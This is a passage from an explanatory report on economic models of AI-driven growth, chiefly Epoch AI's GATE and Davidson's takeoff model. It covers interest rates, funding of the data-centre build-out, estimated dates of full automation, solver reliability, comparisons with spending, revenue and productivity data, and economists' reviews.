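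In GATE, the planner consumes or invests everything the economy makes, so output never lacks buyers. According to *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), predictions of very fast growth assume, among other things, that somebody will buy the output and that firms will invest to produce it. Under a reinvestment rule, weak demand would slow AI directly, because companies would have less revenue to spend on chips.

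### Saving and interest rates

In a market economy, people also have to be willing to save. In October 2026 the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde published an estimate of how much saving affects growth, probably from the work that appeared in November as *Saving for the Machines* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), the economy in his model grows by 11.7% a year if households choose the best level of saving. If the saving rate stays at 23%, his US benchmark for 2025, it grows by only 2.2% with the same technology.

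Saving rises in his model mainly because automation increases capital's share of income. The standard Ramsey model gives the same result. When growth is steady, the best saving rate is

saving rate = capital share × (growth + depreciation) / (return + depreciation)

With Epoch's preferences and a depreciation rate of 6.5%, the saving rate is 21% if the capital share is 35% and the economy grows by 2% a year. It rises to 57% if the capital share is 90% and growth is 11.7%. People who kept saving 21% in the second case would miss most of the available growth.

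Growth can still be fast when people save a constant share of their income, as they do in the textbook Solow model. Moll and Imas get explosive growth from an extended version of that model. The outcome depends on whether automation raises the output from each machine enough for that constant share to pay for rapid expansion.

In Fernández-Villaverde's model, technology follows the same path in both cases, so his result concerns growth after automation, not the date of full automation. His model also includes hand-to-mouth households, which have no savings and so don't earn the higher returns. They lose the equivalent of two-fifths to two-thirds of their consumption. He estimates that temporarily keeping their consumption on its previous trend would cost at most a fifth of GDP. GATE has only one type of household, so its planner never faces this problem.

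In Fernández-Villaverde's model, the ten-year real interest rate (the rate after inflation) jumps from 5.1% to 13.6% when automation begins. The actual rate on US government bonds was 2.77% on October 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had already used this kind of gap to judge what investors expect from AI, in an essay that became the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Without the risk of extinction, the relationship is the Ramsey rule again:

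real interest rate = discount rate + σ × growth

Here σ measures how much people want to even out their consumption over time, as η does in GATE. With a discount rate of 1% and σ at 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022, the 30-year US real rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly wrong.

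They supported the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years. But the data cover only a few decades, the ten-year periods overlap, and the four economies tend to grow at the same time, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points.

The US ten-year rate has risen from 1.6% to 2.77% since the end of 2022. On the line that Chow and colleagues fitted to their data, this would correspond to growth rising from 2.6% to about 3.8% a year. Government borrowing or central bank policy could also explain the increase, so it is at most weak evidence that investors expect AI to speed up growth. The increase is also far smaller than explosive growth would imply.

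GATE's planner is much less patient than bond investors seem to be. Its preferences imply a real return of about 8% when growth is an ordinary 2% a year and 48.5% when it is 30%. The $25 trillion investment therefore doesn't result from an unusually patient planner, and a lower discount rate would increase it.

Low interest rates might not mean that investors expect little from AI, though. The research presented in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models people who differ from one another instead of one typical household. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A worker who fears losing income to AI may well want more safe bonds even if the economy as a whole is about to boom.

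Both theories imply that AI companies would find it expensive to raise capital. If Chow and colleagues are right, explosive growth makes all borrowing expensive. In the other model, governments can borrow at almost no interest, but a company whose profits depend on AI has to offer shareholders a return of more than 20% a year. In both, the investors who believe most strongly in rapid growth would demand the highest returns for funding it.

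### Who pays for the build-out

The largest US cloud companies were expected to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026, according to an item in Marginal Revolution's *Saturday assorted links*. Companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have paid for much of their construction with cash from older businesses, including advertising, software and online retail, and have borrowed more since 2025. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have depended more on selling shares.

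These sources of money don't fit a rule that reinvests only AI revenue. A search engine's advertising profits can pay for chips years before AI earns anything. Shareholders can also wait for returns if they expect large profits later, which makes them the closest equivalent to GATE's planner. Lenders, however, usually want interest from the start, even if the data centre has no customers yet.

Econbrowser's *The Marginal Efficiency of Investment Equation Interpreted in 2024-26* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn, provides some evidence that expectations are driving the spending. US business investment rose as a share of GDP despite higher interest rates, which would normally reduce it. Chinn attributes the rise to AI improving the prospects for future profits. Investment in everything except computers and software fell as a share of GDP. GATE's planner also moves money from ordinary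 capital to AI, but higher interest rates alone could have caused that fall.

Davidson's rule after the wake-up probably describes this period best. Companies have noticed what AI might be worth and are buying chips about as fast as suppliers can make them, but they are spending far less than a quarter of the world's output. They can keep spending ahead of AI revenue only while their older businesses earn enough cash or shareholders and lenders are willing to wait. After that, the growth of computing power would depend much more on ε.

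## When full automation arrives in the models

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, the third year of the simulation. Potlogea and Ho think this is extremely unlikely. They wanted the model to answer broader questions, such as how much automation it takes to speed up growth. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, but AI must be able to do 50–70% of tasks before growth exceeds 30%, the threshold for explosive growth.

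Another GATE run switches on all three of the model's optional restrictions: displaced workers can't change tasks, research looks less rewarding than it is, and investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. Growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. It still becomes explosive around full automation, but in both runs full automation is possible by assumption.

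The post that launched *GATE* gives a wider range for growth during automation, from 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year.

### Published dates

Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, said in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How Close Are We to AGI?* that the model's default settings give "maybe" 10 or 15 years until full automation, which would be 2035 to 2040. That is the closest thing to an official date, since Epoch doesn't state a year in the text of its paper, documentation or posts about GATE. Erdil expected the model to show large economic effects within three or four years.

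Erdil's estimate and the growth figures together suggest that the default run starts fast and then slows down. Growth of 23% suggests that AI can do around 30% of tasks by the end of 2027. To get there, the largest training run, measured in effective compute, has to grow by 3.7 orders of magnitude in three years, or about 17-fold a year. The remaining 4.6 orders of magnitude take 7 to 12 years, at 2.4- to 4.5-fold a year. A fast start makes sense because the planner can make a one-time shift of existing chips into training.

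The launch post also says that, even on conservative assumptions, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model could get there without any increase in spending. With the default training requirement of 10^36.5 operations, automating half of all tasks takes a five-order-of-magnitude increase in effective compute, which chips and algorithms would supply in about 15 years if they kept improving at their starting rates. If the requirement were 10^41 operations, automating half of all tasks this way would take more than two decades.

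Davidson's takeoff model gives explicit dates. Its online Monte Carlo analysis runs the model 10,000 times, according to Epoch AI, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges that reflect Davidson's beliefs.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can automate 20% of tasks | 2027 | 2038 | 2058 | 2088 |
| AI can automate 100% of tasks | 2029 | 2043 | 2070 | 2100 or later |
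| Years from 20% to 100% | 0.8 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Years from 5% to 20% growth of world output | 0.7 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 12.2 |

Full automation happens before 2100 in 89% of the runs. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for the takeoff, probably because its runs used a different version of the inputs.

These dates now look late under the model's own assumptions. The median year in which companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value is 2036, but AI spending already resembles what Davidson expected after the wake-up. Median full automation comes about seven years after the median wake-up, so a wake-up in 2025 would put full automation around 2032.

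A rough update of the inputs gives a similar answer. The median training requirement is about 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. If physical training compute quadruples every year and software efficiency has grown, and keeps growing, by 70% a year, the largest training run reaches that requirement in 2036. If software efficiency triples every year instead, the date is 2033. Neither calculation includes any speed-up from AI itself.

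### Calculating the date by hand

A similar calculation works for GATE. At the start of 2025, after the allowance for extra inference, the largest training run was 8.3 orders of magnitude short of full automation. The time needed is

years = 8.3 / log10(yearly growth factor of effective training compute)

| Growth per year | Years until AI starts to automate new tasks | Years until full automation | Date |
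|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.0 | 17.4 | 2042 |
| About 7-fold | 2.9 | 10 | 2035 |
| 22-fold | 1.8 | 6.2 | 2031 |

The middle row assumes that physical training compute quadruples and software efficiency grows by 70% every year. The bottom row uses the pace at which automation typically rises from 20% to 100% in Davidson's simulations.

Ten years of sevenfold growth would require physical training compute to grow by six orders of magnitude. Better chips would supply 1.2 of them at the current rate of improvement, and devoting half of the world's AI chips to the largest training run would supply another two. The remaining 2.8 would have to come from higher spending on chips, which would rise from $200 billion a year to about $135 trillion, more than the world economy now produces. Erdil says on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that he expects cost to slow the growth of computing power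 around 2030, unless AI has by then made the economy grow much faster.

Suppose instead that spending on chips rises to 10% of today's world output, or $11 trillion a year, and stays there. Higher spending then contributes 1.7 orders of magnitude, and the larger share for training contributes two. Chips and algorithms have to supply the other 4.6, which takes 13 years at their starting rates of improvement. If spending levels off at 1% of output, full automation takes 16 years. A tenfold difference in the budget moves the date by only about three years. Under GATE's formula, chips would also get cheaper once the stock stopped growing so quickly, which could bring either date forward by up to two and a half years. These dates are close to Erdil's, even though the calculation includes no growth in the rest of the economy.

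### Which assumptions move the date most

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Except in the first row, the baseline is sevenfold growth and full automation after ten years.

| Assumption | Range | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly AI revenue responds to effective compute (ε) | 0.7 to 0.3 | 7 to 17 |
| Training requirement | 10^33 to 10^41 operations | 6 to 15 |
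| Progress in software | Reaches its ceiling at once, to stops completely | 7 to 14 |
| Elasticity between tasks (ρ) | −0.2 to −5 | 8 to 11 |
| Adjustment cost of chips | Mildest to harshest of Epoch's settings | 9 to 12 |

If AI companies reinvest a constant share of their revenue, effective compute grows 14-fold a year when ε is 0.7 and threefold when ε is 0.3. If spending never rose, full automation would take about 36 years, because software would reach its ceiling after 18 years and only better chips would help after that. Moving more chips into training would give a one-time speedup.

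Epoch's range for the training requirement spans eight orders of magnitude. Each additional order of magnitude delays full automation by 1.2 years at sevenfold annual growth and by 2.1 years at threefold growth, so a high requirement causes the longest delay when investment is also weak. Full automation arrives in 2028 with the lowest requirement and 22-fold growth, and in 2051 with the highest requirement and threefold growth.

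Returns to research matter less than the table's range suggests, at least in GATE. The range runs from a software intelligence explosion that reaches the ceiling immediately to a complete halt. Between these extremes, the exponent φ determines how quickly research gets harder. With a constant budget for software research and progress starting at the 70% rate, the estimates of φ in Epoch's documentation, its paper and the chess study give 11.1, 11.7 and 11.9 years. These are close because most of the growth comes from chips. A software ceiling far above 10^4 would change this, since an intelligence explosion could then supply all the growth needed without new chips. If chip research also stopped producing improvements, the time would rise from 14 years to 17.

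The adjustment cost has a fairly small effect on the date of full automation when spending follows a fixed path. A higher cost means that each dollar buys fewer chips, but once growth is steady, the stock of chips still grows as fast as spending and chip efficiency combined. At 2.5-fold growth of the stock, Epoch's harshest settings make the stock about 20 times smaller than the default settings do, which delays full automation by 1.6 years. The mildest settings make the stock five times larger than the default and bring the date forward by 0.9 years.

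A physical limit on chip production would affect the date of full automation much more than the settings of GATE's formula do. If the number of chips could grow by only 22% a year, continuously compounded, as in Davidson's central estimate, full automation would take about 20 years. It would take about 14 years if developers first moved half of the existing chips into one training run.

The elasticity affects the date of full automation only through the money available for investment. Suppose spending on AI is proportional to world output, and AI labour is plentiful enough for output to reach its ceiling. When AI can do 80% of tasks, output is 12 times its starting level with the default ρ of −0.65, but only 3.2 times with ρ at −5. Investors with the lower ρ have about a quarter as much to spend as in the default case, which delays full automation by roughly eight months at sevenfold annual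 growth. With ρ at −0.2, they would have 30 times as much as in the default case, and full automation could arrive 1.8 years earlier. That is an upper limit, since buildings and machines could hardly keep up with such an increase.

Epoch AI gives a somewhat different list of the parameters that, in its experience, matter most: the training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction, and the returns to research on chips and algorithms. Erdil would add the adjustment costs and the elasticity. Their lists omit the investment rule, which isn't a setting in GATE because a planner always chooses investment. The planner also reacts to every other setting. If chip research becomes more productive, for example, the planner may buy more chips as well as better ones, so returns to research could shift the date more in GATE than in the hand calculation.

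Epoch AI's current documentation still lists a full sensitivity analysis of GATE as future work. Epoch AI has published a sensitivity analysis of Davidson's model, but called it "superficial". The ranking of the lower rows in the table is uncertain until someone runs GATE many times with different settings.

### Faster growth without an earlier date

The effect of the FLOP gap fraction is the clearest reason to treat the date of full automation and the growth rate separately. With sevenfold growth, lowering the fraction from 55% to 40% means that AI starts to automate new tasks after almost five years instead of three, but still finishes in year ten. The same amount of automation then takes five years instead of seven, so the economy grows more slowly at first and faster later. Someone who looked only at growth in 2028 might wrongly conclude that full automation was further away.

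The elasticity works in a similar way. At sevenfold growth, AI goes from performing 10% of all tasks to 50% in a little over three years. If displaced workers move to other tasks and ordinary capital stays fixed, output can grow by about 36% a year during that time when ρ is −0.65, but by only 16% when it is −5. The lower ρ therefore more than halves the growth rate in these years but delays full automation by less than a year. Economists who expect strong bottlenecks and AI researchers who expect early full automation could both be right.

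Erdil says on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that a large economic boost from automating half of all tasks can bring full automation sooner, because it pays for more chips and research. The size of this effect depends on how a model sets investment. A planner who spends a fifth of world output on AI before the boost has less room to increase that spending than companies that can spend only what they earn.

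### How reliable the solver is

GATE's dates also depend on whether the program finds the planner's best plan. According to *GATE*, the planner makes five independent choices for each year. Four divide output between consumption and the different investments, and the fifth sets how much computing power goes to training. The program normally covers 160 years, so it has to choose 800 numbers, though it shows users only the first 80 years.

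The program uses gradient descent to search for the numbers that maximize welfare. It starts with a guess, calculates how a small change in each number would affect welfare, and moves all of them in the direction that raises it. It repeats this until the improvements become very small or it reaches a limit on the number of steps. The search can end at a local optimum, where no small change raises welfare but a very different set of numbers would. The published paper still contains a drafting note suggesting that the authors explain anything they do to avoid this.

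The program checks its solution in two ways. First, it solves a much simpler version, in which the planner makes one set of choices for each phase of automation instead of for each year. If the simpler plan produces more welfare, the full solution must be wrong. Second, it solves the full problem again with a different welfare formula for very high consumption. Under the normal formula, extra consumption adds very little welfare when people are already extremely rich, so the program may have little information about how to improve the plan. These checks can expose a bad solution, but passing them doesn't prove that it is the best one.

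The simulation is also fairly coarse. It moves in one-year steps, although Epoch found that other step lengths give similar answers if they are short enough. At the 17-fold growth implied by the default run's first years, AI would learn to do almost a fifth of all tasks in a single step. When the program assigns digital workers, it represents the range of tasks with only 20 points.

Epoch advises particular caution with ρ, the welfare parameter η and the FLOP gap, because extreme values can make the calculation unstable or produce sudden jumps in automation. Greenblatt found one combination of settings for which the simulation never finished. Tasks become almost perfect complements when ρ is very negative. The paper says this also happens when ρ is just below zero, but that is wrong, because the elasticity of substitution approaches 1 as ρ approaches zero.

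When a result is surprising, Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly and rerunning the model. If a small parameter change moves the date of full automation by a decade, a solver error is a more likely cause than the economics. A date that shifts gradually over several runs is more credible, although the solver could make the same mistake each time.

Even if the model were solved exactly, its results would be least reliable at the beginning and end of the run. The planner is free to choose investment in the first year, so spending and growth can differ greatly from today's. Epoch AI warns that the model's predictions are probably poor close to full automation and afterwards. For example, once AI can do every task, the planner stops training new systems altogether, although better AI might still be useful for work that no human can do. Epoch therefore recommends using GATE to study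 how investment, automation and growth affect one another, and does not present its output as a forecast.

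## The models against data on spending, revenue and output

GATE's simulation starts in 2025, so there are now almost two years of data to compare with it. Epoch used some data to set the starting values, which makes the comparison less direct.

### Fitting a model to the present

Epoch could measure some of GATE's starting values, such as the size of the labour force, and took others from earlier research. It chose the rest so that the model reproduces observed numbers. For example, it set general productivity so that the starting capital and labour produce $110 trillion a year.

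The figure of $200 billion a year for chips is closer to an observation. Major AI firms spent about $50 billion a quarter in 2024, and Epoch multiplied that by four to get the annual figure. *GATE* gives a range of $50 billion to $800 billion.

Nobody can count the tasks that computers already do, so Epoch inferred from computing's share of output that 10% of tasks were automated at the model's start. In the model, people pay for computing only because it does some of their tasks. Epoch estimates that computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% of gross world product by the 2000s, which corresponds to 10% of tasks in its production function. It also cites the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. Epoch considers anything from 5% to 20% plausible.

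The inference depends on how much computing power there is. If computing earns what it adds to output, GATE's formulas give approximately

AI earnings / wages = f / (1 − f) × x^ρ

Here f is the share of tasks automated, and x is the ratio of digital workers per automated task to people per remaining task. With the default settings, x is about 8,000. Labour that abundant is cheap, so computing earns only about 0.03% of what workers earn, or $23 billion a year. By comparison, 0.1% of output would be $110 billion. The table shows what fraction of tasks computers must already do for computing to earn a given share of output.

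| Computing power (operations a year) | Tasks automated if computing earns 0.1% of output | Tasks automated if it earns 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10% | 13% |
| 10^28 (default) | 17% | 21% |
| 10^29 | 25% | 29% |

Epoch AI's 10% fits a 0.1% share only at the bottom of its range for computing power. This may be because the 0.1% figure dates from the 2000s, when there were far fewer chips. However, a footnote in the paper and Epoch AI's documentation both describe matching the current share.

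### Different dates from the same starting point

The starting values barely constrain the date of full automation. The next table shows three combinations of settings, all within Epoch's ranges, that have the same starting economy. In all three, effective training compute is assumed to grow sevenfold a year.

| Training requirement (operations) | FLOP gap fraction | AI starts on new tasks | Tasks automated at the start of 2029 | Full automation |
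|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^34 | 41% | Late 2027 | 35% | 2032 |
| 10^36.5 | 55% | Late 2027 | 25% | 2035 |
| 10^41 | 68% | Late 2027 | 18% | 2040 |

The automated share is the same in all three cases until late 2027, so data on automation could start to distinguish them only in 2028. GATE's planner would invest differently in each case because it is assumed to know which one it is in, but real investors don't know this. Prices, wages and interest rates might help to distinguish the cases earlier, but GATE doesn't calculate them, which Epoch lists among the model's limitations.

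Software progress is easier to observe, but the estimated rate depends on what is measured. Epoch's doubling time of 16 months is longer than most studies find, because Epoch expects slower progress towards automating every task than on a narrow test. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. If physical training compute also quadrupled every year, that rate would bring full automation forward from 2035 to 2032. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a still faster trend, with the price of a given level of performance falling 13-fold a year. GATE's starting rates for chips and software together imply that the price of effective compute falls only 2.2-fold a year.

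Simpler models have the same problem. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts from 2024 that use one formula:

productivity gain = tasks exposed to AI × share worth automating × cost saving × labour share

Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, that automation would cut their labor costs by 27%, and that labor made up 53.5% of total costs. Multiplied together, these inputs give a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% for the same inputs and got 6.8%. Surveys and company records can eventually show whose inputs were closer, but they can't test GATE's assumption about how much training compute full automation requires.

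### Spending and revenue

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle invested more than $400 billion in 2025, up from $97 billion in 2020, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The projection for 2026 is over $800 billion, more than the companies' combined operating cash flow. They spent about $150 billion in the first quarter, still well below that pace, according to *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026).

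These totals include some investment unrelated to AI, but are tiny compared with the $25 trillion that GATE's planner invests in the first year. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the whole US build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is less than half of what the planner invests in its first year, though it would be larger relative to the economy than the railway boom was.

Revenue has grown faster than spending, from a much lower level. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue converted to a yearly rate. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI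 annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives OpenAI's as $50 billion in early October, $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested. The two add up to about $131 billion, a little over 0.1% of world output.

These figures allow a rough estimate of ε, the exponent that links AI revenue to effective compute in a reinvestment rule. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year and software doubles in efficiency every 16 months, effective compute grows about 4.4-fold a year. From January to October, the two companies' revenue grew at an annualized rate of almost sixfold, which gives an ε of 1.2. From August to October the rate was only 2.4-fold, which gives 0.6. If companies reinvested a constant share of revenue, computing power would accelerate without limit with an ε of 1.2, while full automation would arrive in 2034 with an ε of 0.6.

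Neither estimate matches what companies did, because capital spending only doubled while revenue more than quadrupled. Tying spending directly to effective compute gives an exponent a little under 0.5 and full automation in 2037. This seems to fit the 2026 data best, but that could change quickly. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with half due by the end of 2030. It also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

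Prices are a more direct check on GATE's adjustment cost. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other data-centre inputs have become expensive enough to raise overall US inflation. A Federal Reserve note (2026) suggests tracking Korean semiconductor export prices, since Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70% of the world's main type of memory. If those prices rose steeply whenever orders accelerated, that would be evidence of a high adjustment cost.

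### Output and productivity

The economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that without data centres and information-processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of the year (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). This figure could wrongly suggest that AI was producing nearly all US growth, because the calculation subtracts spending on these technologies but not the imports it paid for, and assumes that nothing else would have replaced that spending.

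Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how large the economy would have been without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of this spending went on imports, and finds that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the boom in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, doubles the effect to 0.6%. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise find that AI investment added more to US demand than to GDP growth in 2025.

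These estimates measure the effect of building data centres, and Furman leaves out any productivity gains from AI. They therefore can't be used to test GATE's main mechanism, in which growth comes from the work AI does once the data centres are running. In GATE, construction by itself adds nothing to world output, because it displaces consumption or other investment. In the United States, other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

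Productivity is the better test, and so far it shows little effect from AI. US labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, cites growth of just 0.07% in a measure that removes the effect of extra capital and adjusts for how hard companies work their existing staff and equipment. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on productivity has been small and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

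In GATE's default run, world output grows 23% in 2027, which would add about $27 trillion, or four-fifths of the US economy. Even if data-centre spending keeps rising by half a per cent of GDP a year, US output in Furman's simulation is only 0.7% higher by the end of 2028 than it would have been without the build-out. Almost all of the gap between the two forecasts would have to come from AI doing far more work.

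### Recalibrating the automated share

The starting share of 10% can be updated with newer data. The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing power is about $250 billion a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026). Epoch's later sales data imply about 10^29 effective operations a year at the end of 2025, after adding a year of software progress and applying Epoch's earlier tenfold discount for unusable capacity. In the first table, that number of operations and the spending, which is roughly 0.2% of world output, correspond to 29% of tasks.

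Raising the starting share from 10% to 29% hardly changes the model's later predictions. Full automation still takes the same amount of training. Halfway from the starting share to full automation, AI can do 55% of tasks in the original version and 65% in the new one. In both versions, people have by then lost half of the tasks they started with, so output can rise to 3.1 times its starting level.

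The automated share that goes with each growth rate changes. Growth above 20% would now need about 45% automation, whereas the default run can reach it at 30%. Initial earnings from computing are also ten times as high, so a rule that reinvested them would begin with ten times the budget.

Revenue growth is harder to fit than the level of revenue. Effective compute grew about fivefold in 2025. If AI had kept doing the same tasks, GATE's elasticity implies that AI's earnings would have fallen by about 65% relative to wages, because the extra work would have been worth so little. Instead, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled. Some of that growth may have displaced other uses of AI chips, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But the simplest explanation is that AI took on new tasks, which GATE's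 default settings rule out until late 2027 if effective compute grows sevenfold a year.

Raising the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 77% would fix this by letting AI start on new tasks immediately. AI would then take over about 9% of all tasks a year, and full automation would still come in 2035. But if AI labour were plentiful and displaced workers moved to other tasks, output would already be growing by about 19% a year, which is far faster than it has grown. Even if AI were adding 0.5% a year to output, the same formula would imply that it was taking over only 0.3% of tasks a year.

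No straight line fits both revenue and output. A curve that rises gently now and steeply later could fit both, but it would be compatible with almost any date for full automation, depending on when it steepens. Alternatively, AI may already be able to do many more tasks than companies use it for.

### A delay or a wrong model

In GATE, companies use AI as soon as it can do a task and is worth running, but real companies have to buy it, check it and change how they work. Carollo and colleagues find that although adoption is growing fast, most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. One in five US workers uses AI for work that used to go to a colleague or contractor, according to a survey of 1,106 employed adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. This figure doesn't measure how much of their work AI does.

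Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse at first. A company that spends a year redesigning its work around AI is making an investment, much as if it were building a factory, but statisticians count most of that effort as an ordinary cost. Recorded productivity therefore falls, then rises once the new methods work, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

Some of AI's contribution is missing from the statistics. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a simplified example in which Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made abroad and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys it for $50,000. US statistics subtract the full $50,000 as an import but don't count Nvidia's $30,000 as an export. Taiwan's statistics leave out the $30,000 too, so it doesn't appear in gross world product. Epoch AI estimates that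 this has lowered recorded US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, which is large relative to the latest quarterly figure, an annual rate of 1.5%.

Improvements in quality are also hard to record. According to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US production of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. But other companies use much of this AI to make their own products. Counting it properly would raise both the recorded output of AI companies and the recorded inputs of their customers, so GDP would change much less.

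Measurement errors of this size could hide a modest gain, but not growth near 23%. A hidden boom should also show up in incomes. Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, includes Nvidia's missing value, yet it was 0.9% lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

Slow adoption is a more serious possibility, and the best way to test it is to follow companies that reorganised around AI early. If the gains are only delayed, output per worker at these companies should exceed that of similar firms after two or three years, and the gap should widen as AI improves. If GATE underestimates bottlenecks, AI will do a growing share of the work at these companies, but their output will level off because the remaining human tasks limit it.

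## How economists and AI forecasters received the models

The economists who reviewed GATE thought it was useful, but two of them considered its growth prediction for 2027 nearly impossible. An AI safety researcher who also reviewed it thought its predictions were too slow.

Ben Golub was the most favourable. In his review, published by Epoch AI, he recommends publication and thinks a leading economics journal might take the paper. He approves of the limits GATE places on AI, which he says technology leaders often ignore. His only real disagreement is with the idea that the economy accumulates labour. He considers several of the model's assumptions controversial, but writes that putting them into formulas gives people "a starting point to argue about".

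He also complained that, after reading the paper, he couldn't explain its main idea to a colleague on the way to the car park. He suggested starting with a much smaller model, as Charles Jones often does. A smaller model would also have helped readers who doubt GATE's results, because they can't easily tell which of its many parts produces them.

Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on a review that Epoch AI published, thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how AI's earnings pay for more chip factories. But when he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, the results were much less aggressive than his median view of AI progress. He couldn't tell which settings caused this and suspected that no settings would reproduce his view. The most likely cause is GATE's treatment of AI research, which he considered a fatal flaw.

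### One chance in a thousand

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin state their beliefs before and after discussing the GATE paper. Both initially put the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. After the discussion, Fradkin raises his estimate by a trivial amount, while Benzell becomes slightly more sceptical after thinking through what would have to happen for growth to be that fast.

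Benzell imagines that an AI able to do every non-physical task arrives the next day. He guesses that a quarter of all work is remote work, which AI could take over without new equipment. Two years is too short to build robots for the rest, or for higher output to pay for much new capital, so nearly all the growth would have to come from remote work.

GATE's own production function supports his view. Few displaced workers could retrain in that time. If they stay in their old jobs, unlimited AI labour on a quarter of tasks raises output by a third in total. To get 23% growth in one year, AI would have to increase the work done on those tasks about eightfold. With the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use, unlimited remote work would raise output by only 8%.

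Benzell and Fradkin see a high chance that scaling alone will produce very powerful AI systems. Benzell allows for an intelligence explosion within a few years, but he objects to inferring GDP growth from such advances.

They also asked whether GATE could help governments and companies plan. Benzell began 90% confident that a model like this would be useful for comparing scenarios. By the end he called it "not quite a practical tool yet", because its short-run predictions are absurd and its predictions after full automation are meaningless. When he chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, the world economy still grew by 10% in 2030, but a planner also needs scenarios in which AI doesn't take off.

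Benzell would let the user set the saving rate directly, as he had suggested to Tamay Besiroglu, one of GATE's developers, a year earlier. He thinks the planner's preferences mostly determine that rate, and in a confusing way. He would also add controls for government budgets and for regulation, such as occupational licensing or safety checks that slow the spread of AI. Faster growth would help governments pay their debts, but higher interest rates and support for displaced workers could cost more than the growth brings in.

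Fradkin thought GATE was more useful as a way for technologists and economists to communicate, since it clearly sets out what technologists believe and lets economists point to what is missing. Benzell agreed and added that an absurd result could mean either that people should prepare for an explosion or that some of the numbers are wrong. Fradkin also noted that many people at Epoch expect a takeoff in about 30 years rather than two, so the default run should not be taken as the organisation's forecast.

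### Criticism from both sides

In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho answered critics of GATE. Sceptics say the model leaves out robots, slow adoption and companies with market power, while some AI researchers say it leaves out a software intelligence explosion and general productivity growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should be optimistic about AI's effect on growth but only moderately confident. They think anyone who is nearly certain either way is probably wrong.

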